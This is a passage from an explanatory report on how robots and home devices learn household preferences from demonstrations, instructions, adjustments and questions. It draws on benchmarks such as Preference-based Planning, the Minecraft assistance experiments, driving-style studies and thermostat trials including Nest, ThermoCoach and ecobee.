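| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
| The examples, which it first summarised as a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

With common sense alone, the model chose sensible places, but often not the ones the person wanted. With rules written by people, it avoided about 70 per cent of the mistakes it made with its own rules.

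A real robot put away 85 per cent of 240 objects correctly. The model chose the right place for every object the robot located, so none of the failures came from getting the preferences wrong. The robot failed to locate some objects, misidentified others and sometimes fumbled the movement.

Forty people also compared TidyBot's choices with those of a simpler method. They preferred TidyBot's 47 per cent of the time and the other method's 19 per cent, and had no preference the rest of the time. But they judged which choices better fitted a set of examples from the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that they would have wanted their own clothes sorted that way.

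TidyBot used a version of GPT-3, and language models have improved a lot since then. Later projects have also tried to learn from more natural evidence. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns partly from the adjustments people make to their surroundings in daily life, sometimes without thinking. However, the researchers still chose the preferences in its benchmark, such as laying everything flat on a table instead of stacking it.

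*LIBERO-PeRM* (October 2026), a robot benchmark, has 312 tasks that each include a personal preference. It covers only preferences that people can express in language, which makes the results easier to check but leaves out the preferences for which watching would be most useful.

### Preference-based Planning

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison between learning a household preference by watching and being told it. Its benchmark, Preference-based Planning, contains 290 preferences: 75 about how to perform a single action, such as filling a cup halfway; 135 about where things go and how to handle them; and 80 about the order of chores. The main experiments, updated in 2026 with newer models, use the last two groups.

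In each test, a model receives three demonstrations with no explanation of what they have in common. It then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. One of the published examples involves somebody who keeps fruit on the bed:

- In one home, the person puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on the table.
- In another, they put a banana and an orange on the bed and a club sandwich on the countertop.
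- In a third, they put a strawberry on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook in the bookcase.

The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The model has to infer that the grape and the banana go on the bed but the pencil doesn't.

The researchers measure error by counting the actions that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The average correct plan has about 16 actions for a placement or handling rule and 36 for an ordering rule.

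This measure counts every action equally, so putting a knife in a cot instead of a drawer would count as no worse than putting a spoon on the wrong shelf. In the fruit example, an older model, Llama 3, put all three objects on the bed, while GPT-4.1 put the fruit there and left the pencil alone. Xu and colleagues consider GPT-4.1's plan better, but add that the pencil should ideally go on the table. If the correct plan includes that, Llama 3's plan needs only two changes to put the pencil on the table instead of the bed, whereas GPT-4.1's needs four extra actions.

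The researchers compared three conditions. The model either planned straight from the demonstrations, put the preference into words before planning, or received the correct preference from the researchers. These are the average errors for the strongest models:

| Model | Type of rule | Straight from demonstrations | Preference put into words first | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Placement and handling | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
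| Claude Opus 4.7 | Placement and handling | 6.72 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Placement and handling | 6.42 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Placement and handling | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | Order of chores | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Order of chores | 21.47 | 13.84 | 9.17 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Order of chores | 22.84 | 12.10 | 10.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Order of chores | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

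Gemini watched video. The other three read an exact record of the actions and the scene, so they didn't have to recognise anything.

Every language model tested satisfied the literal instruction more than 95 per cent of the time. Their plans dealt with the right objects, but often not in the way this particular person wanted.

For placement and handling rules, a correct statement of the preference was far more useful than three demonstrations of it. The strongest models made almost no errors once they had the statement, so most of the difficulty was in learning the preference. This supports part of Russell's argument, because a robot can understand an instruction perfectly and still lack the information it needs. But it counts against the idea that watching is a better way to get that information when the owner can simply say "fruit goes on the bed".

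The researchers supplied the correct statement, but a real owner might give the wrong one, as the Plymouth doctors did when they overrated minor facts about their patients. The results therefore do not show that owners should always state their preferences. GPT-5.5 identified the right placement or handling rule from the demonstrations 92 per cent of the time, and Gemini 63 per cent. If an owner's wrong statement does as much harm as a model's wrong guess, the owner would have to be right more than 63 per cent of the time to improve on Gemini, and more than 92 per cent to improve on GPT-5.5.

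The benchmark also favours stating preferences over watching behaviour, because every preference in it has a short label. Nobody in it has to balance noise against dirt, or recognise a tidy room without being able to define one. The benchmark therefore can't show whether watching would work better for preferences like these, which people find hardest to express.

### Why putting the preference into words helped

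Writing down a preference before planning roughly halved the error for the strongest models. Another test suggests that much of the gain came from telling the model to look for a preference, which the ordinary prompt for planning straight from demonstrations didn't do. When the researchers told Gemini to work out the person's preference but write only the plan, its error on placement and handling rules fell from 8.72 to 4.56. Writing the preference down reduced that error only slightly further, to 4.28, but helped more with the order of chores.

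Another advantage of a written preference is that the owner can read it and correct a mistake, such as "fruit goes on the bed", before the robot acts on it.

Gemini also missed brief but important actions. When it planned directly from a video of somebody washing fruit before cutting it, it often left out the washing. It was much more likely to include the washing if it first noted that the person goes to the sink before using the knife.

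### How much came from watching

To find out what the demonstrations contributed, Xu and colleagues removed them and asked the models to identify the preference from the instruction and the scene alone:

| Model | Type of rule | Correct without demonstrations | Correct with three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Placement and handling | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Placement and handling | 32% | 63% |
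| GPT-5.5 | Order of chores | 19% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Order of chores | 14% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most placement and handling rules without watching, so watching added only 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute the guesses to common sense about where things belong. The models also chose from a list of possible preferences, and the instruction and scene may have ruled out many of the options. A robot in a real home has no such list, so it has to notice, for example, that somebody cares about washing fruit.

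Watching taught the models much more about the order of chores, which common sense rarely settles. One person may reasonably cook before cleaning, and another may clean first. But even with the right order, the models' plans had about ten errors in 36 actions, so learning the preference solves only part of the problem for long jobs.

A home robot would have an advantage over the models in the main experiments because it would usually work in the room where it had watched its owner. When the demonstrations and the test took place in the same room with the same objects, Gemini identified 68 per cent of the ordering rules instead of 52 per cent. More demonstrations generally helped too, although the benefit shrank after the first few, and one older video model sometimes did worse with five than with three.

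However, the researchers gave the models three relevant demonstrations. After six months in a house, a robot would have to find the three useful minutes among thousands of hours of unrelated activity, such as people eating breakfast.

A similar gap appears in software that operates phones. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether seven agents can use a person's past activity to fill in what a request leaves out, and whether they ask about what only the person can tell them. The best scores were 91.6 per cent for completing actions but 47.7 per cent for getting the whole task right for that user.

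### An assistant that infers what somebody is building

The demonstrations in *Preference-based Planning* ended before the model began work. In *AssistanceZero*, the assistant had to infer the goal while the person was still pursuing it. The experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the player could see a transparent plan of a house, so the assistant had to work out from the player's actions which blocks to place or remove. Each correct change earned both of them a point, and each wrong one lost them one.

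An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ended up doing almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned that building usually lost points. An assistant trained with the same method could easily build a house when it was given the plan, so here too the difficulty was finding out what the person wanted.

The researchers had more success when they separated predicting from acting. Their assistant estimates which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, then searches possible actions for a useful one. With a simulated player, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179.

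The simulated player had to behave like a person, but the usual assumptions about rationality worked badly. The researchers trained one simulated player to resemble the noisy-rationality model and another to play as well as possible. After three minutes, these players had finished 79 and 82 per cent of the house, whereas real people had finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with either player also did worst when paired with other simulated players. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of five real people recorded in 18 games.

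Sixteen other people then tested the finished assistant. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained mainly to imitate people, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

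This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal quickly enough to help a real person. But the researchers chose the house, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant could discover what the players themselves wanted. The players could see the entire goal and never had to choose between a window and a wall. They could also undo any mistake by removing a block.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly, where the assistant sees only what the person does. They prove that, with suitable learning methods, the pair's average result will eventually reach at least about 63 per cent of the best they could have achieved together. In the general version, halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many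 rounds. The result also requires the person to follow a particular learning method, which someone doing housework is unlikely to do.

### People who didn't want a car that drove like them

In all these experiments, a machine that correctly inferred the goal behind somebody's behaviour would have given them what they wanted. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this holds for driving.

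Fifteen students drove through a simulated town and along a motorway. In a later session they rode as passengers with four styles of automated driving: an aggressive one, a cautious one, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering, after people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving. The participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers measured how cautious each style was from details such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

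Overall, people preferred a car that drove significantly more cautiously than they did. Between 80 and 93 per cent, depending on the situation, chose the style they thought was most like their own, but about half or more were wrong about which style that was. How cautious people believed their own style to be had a correlation of 0.86 with how cautious their preferred style was, but only 0.40 with how cautious their actual style was.

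A car that copied these people, or learned a reward function from their driving, would have driven too aggressively for many of them. More data would only have made the car a more accurate copy. The problem can arise even when people make no mistakes at the wheel. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control, so someone may want one thing as a driver and another as a passenger.

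The same could happen at home. An owner may carry four wine glasses in one hand but want the robot to carry one at a time. A robot that learned from watching would get this wrong unless it also learned how its owner wants a robot to do the job.

Asking participants whether the car should drive as they do wouldn't have worked either, since most would presumably have agreed and then disliked the result. They could choose a style they liked after experiencing it, which suggests letting owners see a robot carry the glasses before deciding how it should do it.

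The study was small, and all but three of the participants were aged 18 to 24. They chose from only four styles in a simulator that didn't move, so the best available option may not have been what they wanted. The preference for more caution was statistically significant in only two of the four driving situations, and in another people chose a less cautious style than their own on average. Participants may also have assumed that the best driving must be their own, which would explain the strong link between the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs.

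A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found a similar pattern. Only some people preferred a style like their own, and most favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. Participants also misidentified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings.

### What simulated owners leave out

In Preference-based Planning, the researchers choose a preference and a program acts it out, so the simulated person's behaviour always matches what they want. That person never leaves the washing-up because they are tired, or moves the post because their partner will complain. A simulation could only have shown that people want a car to drive differently from them if somebody had built that difference into it.

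Other tests simplify people in the same way. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses kitchen and tidying tasks with one fixed set of invented preferences for each benchmark. In one benchmark, the user always ranks Coke above Pepsi and Pepsi above Sprite. A real owner might drink Coke but want the robot to serve Sprite to guests.

These simplifications also make simulations useful. Xu and colleagues could tell bad planning from bad inference only because they knew the correct preference and could give it to the model. They could also remove the demonstrations, or move the test to another room, while keeping everything else the same. In a real home, a misplaced cup could mean that the robot misunderstood its owner, planned badly or followed an outdated preference.

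*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) recorded which robot actions participants preferred, along with their answers to a questionnaire about their background and personality. Preferences varied widely between people, which a single invented profile doesn't reflect, but the questionnaire answers could help a model predict what a particular person would choose. Asking people what they want a robot to do also avoids the problem in the driving study, because it doesn't assume that they want the robot to act as they would.

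### A plan for repeated teaching in a home

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology plan to study how people without technical training teach a robot over several visits. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design but reports no results. The participants will be people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours. They will physically guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks in the Aware Home, a house built for research.

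One group will make three visits, the first for training, and the other will make only the two later visits. At those later visits, both groups will get automated advice on breaking a task into steps and can watch the robot try what it has learned, either in reality or as an augmented-reality preview. On the final visit, both groups will choose their own tasks.

The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how well people predict its performance, and how usable, trustworthy and tiring they find the system. These measures should show whether carers can teach a robot skills without an expert beside them. They are less likely to show whether the robot learns priorities, such as when to work quietly, because the participants will be deliberately teaching it tasks in a house where they don't live.

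## What happened when home devices were programmed or left to learn

A thermostat is far simpler than a tidying robot, but it is useful evidence because people have both programmed thermostats and let them learn in their own homes. The owner of a programmable thermostat specifies a schedule of temperatures for each part of the week, while a learning thermostat builds the schedule from what people do. Either way, the owner has to decide what to aim for and live with the result, which participants in the experiments with grids and simulated cars never had to do. The owner also has only a few considerations to balance, mainly comfort and the energy bill.

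### Schedules that people wrote themselves

Energy Star, a US government programme that endorses energy-efficient products, stopped endorsing programmable thermostats in 2009. Meier, Ueno and colleagues (2019), in *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?*, explain that people had long found the devices difficult to operate and that there was too little documented evidence of savings. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, cite earlier findings that people often install the devices incorrectly and most don't use the programming features as intended.

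The usual way to save energy with a thermostat is a setback, which lets the house get cooler in winter, or warmer in summer, while people are out or asleep. Many people never program one. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues studied 36 homes in Virginia, 15 of which started with a schedule that kept the same temperature day and night. In 25 of the 36 households, somebody had a master's degree or a doctorate, so lack of education doesn't explain this.

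A constant temperature may be what a household wants, for example if somebody is always at home, but two of the participants had chosen it because of a mistaken belief. Jim kept his house at about 76°F (24°C) because he had grown up being told that a single setting uses the least energy. Steven also thought that letting the house warm up and cooling it again would probably use more energy than keeping it steady. A house takes in less heat when the inside temperature is closer to the outside temperature, so letting it warm up for a while usually saves energy. Both men knew that they wanted to be comfortable without wasting energy, but they chose the wrong settings because they misunderstood how houses heat up, much as participants in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment misunderstood how rewards add up.

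Meier and colleagues looked at the settings in 8,575 American homes whose owners had volunteered data from their internet-connected ecobee thermostats. In winter, people turned the temperature down by about 1°C on average when they went to sleep, whereas Energy Star recommends about 5°C. The size of the change differed greatly between homes. The average would also be 1°C if four in five households changed nothing and the fifth followed the recommendation.

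The same data show that people don't simply accept a manufacturer's default temperatures. On average, their homes were cooler than ecobee's defaults in winter, which saves energy, and also in summer, which uses more. Meier and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they looked only at averages, but people seem to correct a setting when they can feel that it is wrong.

Energy Star's decision shows that programmable thermostats had not reliably saved energy, but owners may still have got what they wanted. Someone who programs a warm evening and gets one has specified the objective correctly, however much the heating costs.

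### A thermostat that learned from adjustments

The computer scientist Michael Mozer tried automatic learning for several months in his own home, known as the Adaptive House. Yang and Newman report in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* that he concluded such a house has to help its occupants understand how it works, so that they can respond sensibly when part of it fails. Mozer had designed the systems himself, so an ordinary household would presumably need even more help.

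Households in the United States could buy a learning thermostat from October 2011, when the Nest went on sale for $249, while a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. After about a week, the Nest produced its first schedule from the changes people made to the temperature, and it kept revising that schedule. A separate feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature if a motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

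Nest, the company that made it, says its early trials showed that users need to be in control, so it decided that the automatic schedule should never choose a temperature the customer hadn't selected. The company also reports that automatic scheduling and Auto-Away together saved 19.8 per cent on cooling and 16.2 per cent on heating in peak seasons. But it measured those savings against a thermostat held constantly at the household's own 90th-percentile temperature. Suppose a family heats its home to 21°C for three hours every evening and to 18°C for the rest of the day. Nest would calculate their savings as if, without a Nest, they would have kept the home at 21°C day and night, even if they had always turned the old thermostat down by hand.

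In an independent study in 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest, ten of whom also kept diaries, usually for three weeks. Most were happy with it overall, mainly because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone. Opinions of its learning were more divided. Nine people, many of whom kept regular hours or steady temperatures, said it remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it didn't work well.

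One owner was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. When his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, came to visit, he turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat learned the lower setting as a daily habit. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained.

The owner knew what he wanted and could have explained it in one sentence, but the device had no convenient way for him to say that a change was temporary. The change fitted either a visitor or a new routine, at least until the daughter went home. The earlier example was similar, because the owner's behaviour fitted either a bad back or a precious vase.

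Learning more slowly would only have replaced this mistake with another. A thermostat that adopts a new setting after people have chosen it three days in a row will learn the preferences of any guest who stays for a long weekend. If it waits for 14 days, it will ignore most visitors, but an owner who starts working from home will have to correct it every day for two weeks. Participants complained about both kinds of error. One called the Nest "arrogant" because it wouldn't keep to the temperature chosen for that evening.

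A tidying robot would face the same choice. If its owner moves the vase to a high shelf, the robot should put it there every evening afterwards if the owner's child has just learned to walk, but not if the owner moved it while a friend's toddler was visiting.

Yang and Newman acknowledge that the Nest could have used more information, such as who was at home, the humidity and the weather outside. They argue that this wouldn't be enough, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting people flag exceptions. The thermostat would learn from ordinary adjustments automatically, and the owner would do something extra only when it should forget a change. This would be simple to build, but people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional. It might be easier to tell afterwards, though few owners would want to review a week of settings.

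### When people changed their behaviour because of the thermostat

A learning thermostat uses each adjustment as evidence of the temperature somebody wants, but people also adjusted the Nest for other reasons. One owner adjusted it constantly in the first week because it was fun, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased the schedule, started again and limited himself to about three changes a day. Later he deleted some temporary settings that the Nest had remembered, and then it stopped learning. He never found out why and thought it was probably his own fault.

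This owner was trying to teach the thermostat without knowing how it learned. Milli and Dragan's argument about teaching assumes that a teacher can choose the actions most informative for the learner. Yang and Newman's participants couldn't do this because they didn't know whether the thermostat was still learning, how much data it needed, or what happened when several people changed the temperature.

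Old thermostats also distorted people's behaviour. One woman found hers so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of raising the temperature. A machine watching her might have inferred that she liked cold rooms. Once she had a Nest thermostat, changing the temperature was easy, so her adjustments became better evidence of what she wanted.

For others, easy adjustment made their behaviour worse evidence of what they wanted. Somebody who woke up cold could turn up the heating from bed without thinking about the cost, and the thermostat could then build that choice into the schedule. One participant prevented this by setting the schedule by hand, so that it reflected only his own preferences. He thought other members of his family chose unnecessarily high or low temperatures and often forgot to change them before going out. He might have been right about the waste, or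 they might have wanted different temperatures from him, and the thermostat could not distinguish between the two.

Auto-Away made a different kind of mistake because it relied on a manufacturer's rule that treated a lack of detected movement as a sign that the house was empty. The rule failed when people sat still or were in another room. One man was working at home when the temperature rose to around 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, but didn't trust that this would work, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he regretted turning it off, because the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, Auto-Away at some point made the opposite error, failing to switch on in an empty house and wasting energy.

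The study can't show how common any of these problems were among Nest owners. The participants were mostly well-off men with technical jobs, and 18 of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostat were male. They had wanted the thermostat enough to install it, which probably made them unusually patient with it. They also used its first version. A newer device that understands speech could let an owner say "just while my daughter is here", though the owner would still have to remember to say it.

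### Schedules suggested from observation

ThermoCoach, a system built by researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Michigan, watched when people were at home but left the choice of schedule to them. The researchers tested it against both manual programming and the Nest's automatic learning in the summer of 2014. Pisharoty (2014), in *ThermoCoach*, reports that they fitted sensors in 39 homes for three months. Every home in the trial used a Nest thermostat, so the groups didn't differ in the quality of the screen or the phone app, only in how they got their schedules:

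| Group | How the home got its schedule | Energy cost (manual = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People programmed it, with the automatic features off | 100 |
| Automatic | The Nest learned it from their adjustments and used Auto-Away | 107 |
| ThermoCoach | The system suggested schedules, and people could accept, edit or ignore them | 95 |

ThermoCoach recorded each home's occupancy for about six weeks before making any suggestions. It then emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives, which kept the usual temperatures but added setbacks when the house tended to be empty. The email listed the alternatives' predicted savings as 5, 7 and 10 per cent, and their effects on comfort as "Barely change", "May decrease slightly" and "Will decrease". The household could put a schedule into effect with one click.

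Yang and colleagues report that ThermoCoach homes used 4.7 per cent less energy than the manual group and 12.4 per cent less than the automatic group. In their summary of these results, they do not describe the assignment of homes to the three groups as random, and they give no margins of error.

With so few homes, the margin of error could be wide. If the change in energy use typically varied between homes by 15 percentage points around the group average (an invented figure), the difference between two groups of 13 homes would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The advantage over manual programming could then easily be due to chance, and the advantage over automatic learning would be borderline. If homes weren't assigned at random, the groups may also have differed from the start.

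There is stronger evidence that the emailed suggestions changed people's schedules. Of the 15 homes that had kept a constant temperature, all six in the ThermoCoach group adopted a setback, and none of the other nine did. If six of the 15 were going to change anyway, and chance alone decided which six received suggestions, the probability of this result would be 1 in 5,005. The calculation assumes random assignment, but the difference is large enough that the suggestions probably had an effect.

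The suggestions helped partly because people didn't have to work out a schedule themselves. Jim, who had always believed in a single setting, chose the most comfortable alternative to see how it would work, and said later that he would be more likely to experiment again. Mike chose the same alternative, found it comfortable and kept it. Amy had been cooling her home to 75°F all night. When she saw a suggestion of 79°F for the middle of the night, she realised that her family probably wouldn't notice the difference while asleep. People who have never tried an alternative like this can't reveal a preference for it by adjusting the thermostat.

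### What the suggestions left out

Five of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted none of the suggestions, and four edited one before using it. Many of the residents' objections concerned things the system didn't take into account. It checked whether people were at home but made no allowance for pets, which 25 of the 36 households had. Laura, who kept rabbits, cooled her house to 79°F during the day, but ThermoCoach suggested 87°F (31°C). Emma rejected a suggestion to keep her bedroom warmer because she was already having hot flushes.

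Most owners noticed these problems when they read the suggestions. If the system had learned an objective from the same sensors without showing it to them, the objective would have had the same omissions, and the rabbits would have been affected before anyone noticed. But reading a schedule didn't reveal every problem. Nora accepted one, then noticed that the fish in her tank looked unhappy, and her husband lowered the temperature. Another couple found the house too warm when the wife came home. Yang and colleagues suggest asking directly about pets and sleep, which would take a minute and would be more reliable than trying to detect pets with sensors.

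Liz had the opposite problem, because her behaviour was better evidence of what she wanted than her stated choice. She accepted a suggestion and believed it was working well, but it included a setting of 83°F, higher than she had expected. Whenever she noticed this temperature on the thermostat, she turned it down by hand, and it didn't occur to her to check the schedule. When an interviewer pointed out the setting, she said the system should have noticed her repeated overrides and suggested something else.

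Mather (2015), in *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*, a University of Virginia press article, reports that participants stayed comfortable while saving energy. The interviews broadly support this, except in the two homes that became too warm. But the study compared the three groups only on energy use and its cost. People in the automatic group may have used more energy because the thermostat learned badly, or because it gave them the cool rooms they wanted. Several of Yang and Newman's participants had said they cared more about comfort than savings, so for them a higher bill could be the correct result.

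### A larger trial

Brandon and colleagues ran a much larger, randomised trial. They recruited 1,385 households in California and offered about half of them a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, while the rest kept their old ones. The device learned how quickly the house heated and cooled, but not what temperatures people liked. Owners still set the schedule themselves, using a phone app and messages that compared their settings with those of similar households. The trial therefore tested whether better programming tools would save energy, not whether learning from behaviour would.

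About 73 per cent of the households offered a thermostat had one successfully installed. The researchers used the random offer to estimate the effect on those homes over 18 months of energy records:

| | Engineers' prediction | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3% less | 0.1% less | 4% less to 4% more |
| Natural gas | 4.0% less | 1.7% more | 2% less to 6% more |

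The ranges follow from the standard errors that Brandon and colleagues report for the combined trial. They exclude the predicted gas saving but not the much smaller predicted electricity saving. The trial showed no sign of the large savings that manufacturers advertise.

To find out why, the researchers examined a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes with the new thermostat. People's schedules were reasonable on average and in line with official advice on saving energy. But people overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. Among households that had chosen efficient settings, the researchers could reproduce the engineers' predictions. They caution that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, since those households may have differed in other ways.

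Brandon and colleagues describe the overrides as people failing to use the technology as its designers intended. For somebody trying to learn what the household wants, they could mean several other things. The schedule may have been wrong from the start, or right for most days but not for a day when somebody was ill. One person may have written it and another may have disagreed, which the researchers couldn't check because the log didn't show who made each change. The owner may even have preferred the schedule on reflection and overridden it because of brief discomfort. A thermostat that learned from the overrides would use more energy in every case, although in the last one the owner might want it to keep to the schedule.

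The same doubt would arise if someone told a tidying robot not to vacuum after six and then asked it to vacuum at half past six on two evenings in a row. The robot should vacuum on those evenings, but whether it should drop the rule depends on why the owner asked.

### One number for comfort and cost

More recent thermostats let owners express a trade-off between comfort and cost directly. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) examines one such thermostat in Ontario, Canada, where electricity costs more at certain times of day. In 2019 ecobee introduced a feature that reduces air conditioning when the price is high. Owners used a slider from 1 to 5 to choose how strongly it should act, with 4 as the default. At 1 it did nothing, and higher settings let the house get warmer. The slider works like a weight in an objective, because it determines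 how much discomfort the thermostat allows in order to save money.

The trial included 2,133 thermostats already in use, whose owners didn't know they were part of an experiment. The company invited a randomly chosen group of 1,319 to turn on new features. About 80 per cent did, but the price feature also required the owner's electricity company and type of tariff. Many people skipped these questions or said their tariff didn't vary by time of day, and only 367 of those invited ended up with the price feature running. More than 90 per cent of Ontario households have a tariff that varies this way, so Blonz and colleagues think many people probably didn't know the answers. People had trouble supplying simple facts about their own homes, before any question of priorities arose.

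Unlike the other trials, this one also measured discomfort. For each hour in which a sensor detected someone moving, the researchers counted the average difference between the actual temperature and the temperature the household preferred. An hour at 74°F counts as 2 degrees of discomfort if someone who prefers 72°F is home, while an empty house counts as none at any temperature.

In homes where the feature was active, air conditioners ran about 7 minutes less per hour, a reduction of 88 per cent, during the most expensive period, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. Average discomfort in those hours rose by only about 0.2°F, and almost all of the increase was in the third of households most often at home during the day. The other two-thirds saved energy without a measurable loss of comfort because they were usually out.

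Much of the benefit therefore came from finding times when the two aims didn't conflict. A household robot can do the same with noise by vacuuming while everyone is out. It then only has to detect when the house is empty, rather than work out how the owner weighs a clean floor against a quiet room. Auto-Away showed that detecting an empty house can be hard.

To calculate discomfort, the researchers assumed that a household's average setting at a particular hour and day of the week in July was what it wanted at the same time in August and September. This is sensible for an average over many homes, but for a single home it repeats the Nest's mistake, since a visitor in July would change the "preferred" temperature for the rest of the summer. The researchers checked this measure against thermostat overrides from the previous summer. Measured discomfort climbed quickly just before people overrode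 their thermostats and then fell, so it reflected something they would act to avoid.

People made such overrides on only about 5 per cent of summer days. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7 a day in California, because Blonz and colleagues counted only overrides made to cool the house during the expensive hours. They argue that people were willing to accept a little discomfort for lower bills. The savings were small, roughly 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

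It is less clear that the slider recorded people's priorities. Over six months, the average setting stayed just below the default of 4. Fewer than ten of the roughly 1,100 households that could change it did so on a typical day, and about as many moved it up as down. Perhaps 4 suited most people, especially those who were out all day. But the ecobee owners studied by Meier and colleagues had moved away from the default temperatures, possibly because they could feel the difference, as nobody can between a 3 and a 4 on a scale of savings. Because everyone in the trial started with the same default, we also can't tell whether they would have been just as content to leave the slider at 2.

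## Experiments that combine instructions, observation and questions

A thermostat can learn very little from a slider its owner never moves. It could learn more by also using the owner's written schedule, manual changes and answers to occasional questions. Several research groups have built systems that combine evidence in this way, though mostly for jobs much simpler than tidying a living room.

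### Many kinds of evidence about one objective

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice that gives evidence about one hidden reward function. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. It can then apply the noisy-rationality model, as in the example of the owner carrying the vase.

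| What the person does | What they could have done | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The chosen route is probably better |
| Demonstrates a chore | Done it any other way | This way is better than most others |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The new path is better than other pushes would have given |
| Switches the robot off | Let it carry on | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |
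| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Behaviour that fits these words is better on average |
| Leaves shoes lined up by the door | Left them anywhere | The arrangement was worth some effort |

One kind of evidence can fill gaps left by another. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. If the robot asks a person to choose between two routes that both reach the goal, the choice can show that the person wants it to stay off the rug, but not whether reaching the goal matters. A demonstration can show both, because the person could have chosen a route that ended somewhere else.

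Similarly, a question can help the robot distinguish between "values the vase" and "has a bad back", which each had a probability of 49 per cent after three trips with the vase. Suppose the robot asks whether it should carry the vase separately itself, so that the owner's back makes no difference. If the owner says yes, and answers as consistently as they act (a β of 1), the probability that they value the vase rises to 72 per cent. If they answer more carefully, with a β of 3, it rises to 95 per cent.

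In many of these cases the robot has to guess what options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong, as in the example of the full cupboard. It can also misjudge why somebody acted. If an owner switches the robot off because the phone is ringing, the robot may conclude that the owner disliked what it was doing.

### A written objective as one more clue

Writing an objective is also a choice, and a robot can treat the result as evidence of what its author wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this approach *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her objective has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the objective literally drives straight in. Their alternative works like this:

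1. The robot takes the objective Alice wrote and the map she had in mind, which contains only dirt, grass and targets.
2. It works out how it would behave on that map if it followed her objective.
3. It considers many possible true reward functions. It gives each a higher probability the better that behaviour would score under it, compared with the behaviour other written objectives would have produced.
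4. A penalty for lava changes nothing on a map without lava, so the robot can't rule one out.
5. On a new map, it draws a sample of the likely reward functions and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them.

The last step is necessary because a robot that planned for the average would ignore its own uncertainty. Suppose a child has left a half-finished jigsaw on the living-room floor, which never happened while anyone was setting up the robot. Driving over it takes one minute, going round takes three, and the robot loses 1 point per minute. Since the robot has no evidence about jigsaws, driving over one might add anything from −10 to +10 points. The average is 0, so a robot that plans for the average scores driving over it at −1 and going round at −3, and drives over it. A robot that plans for the worst scores driving over it at −11, so it goes round.

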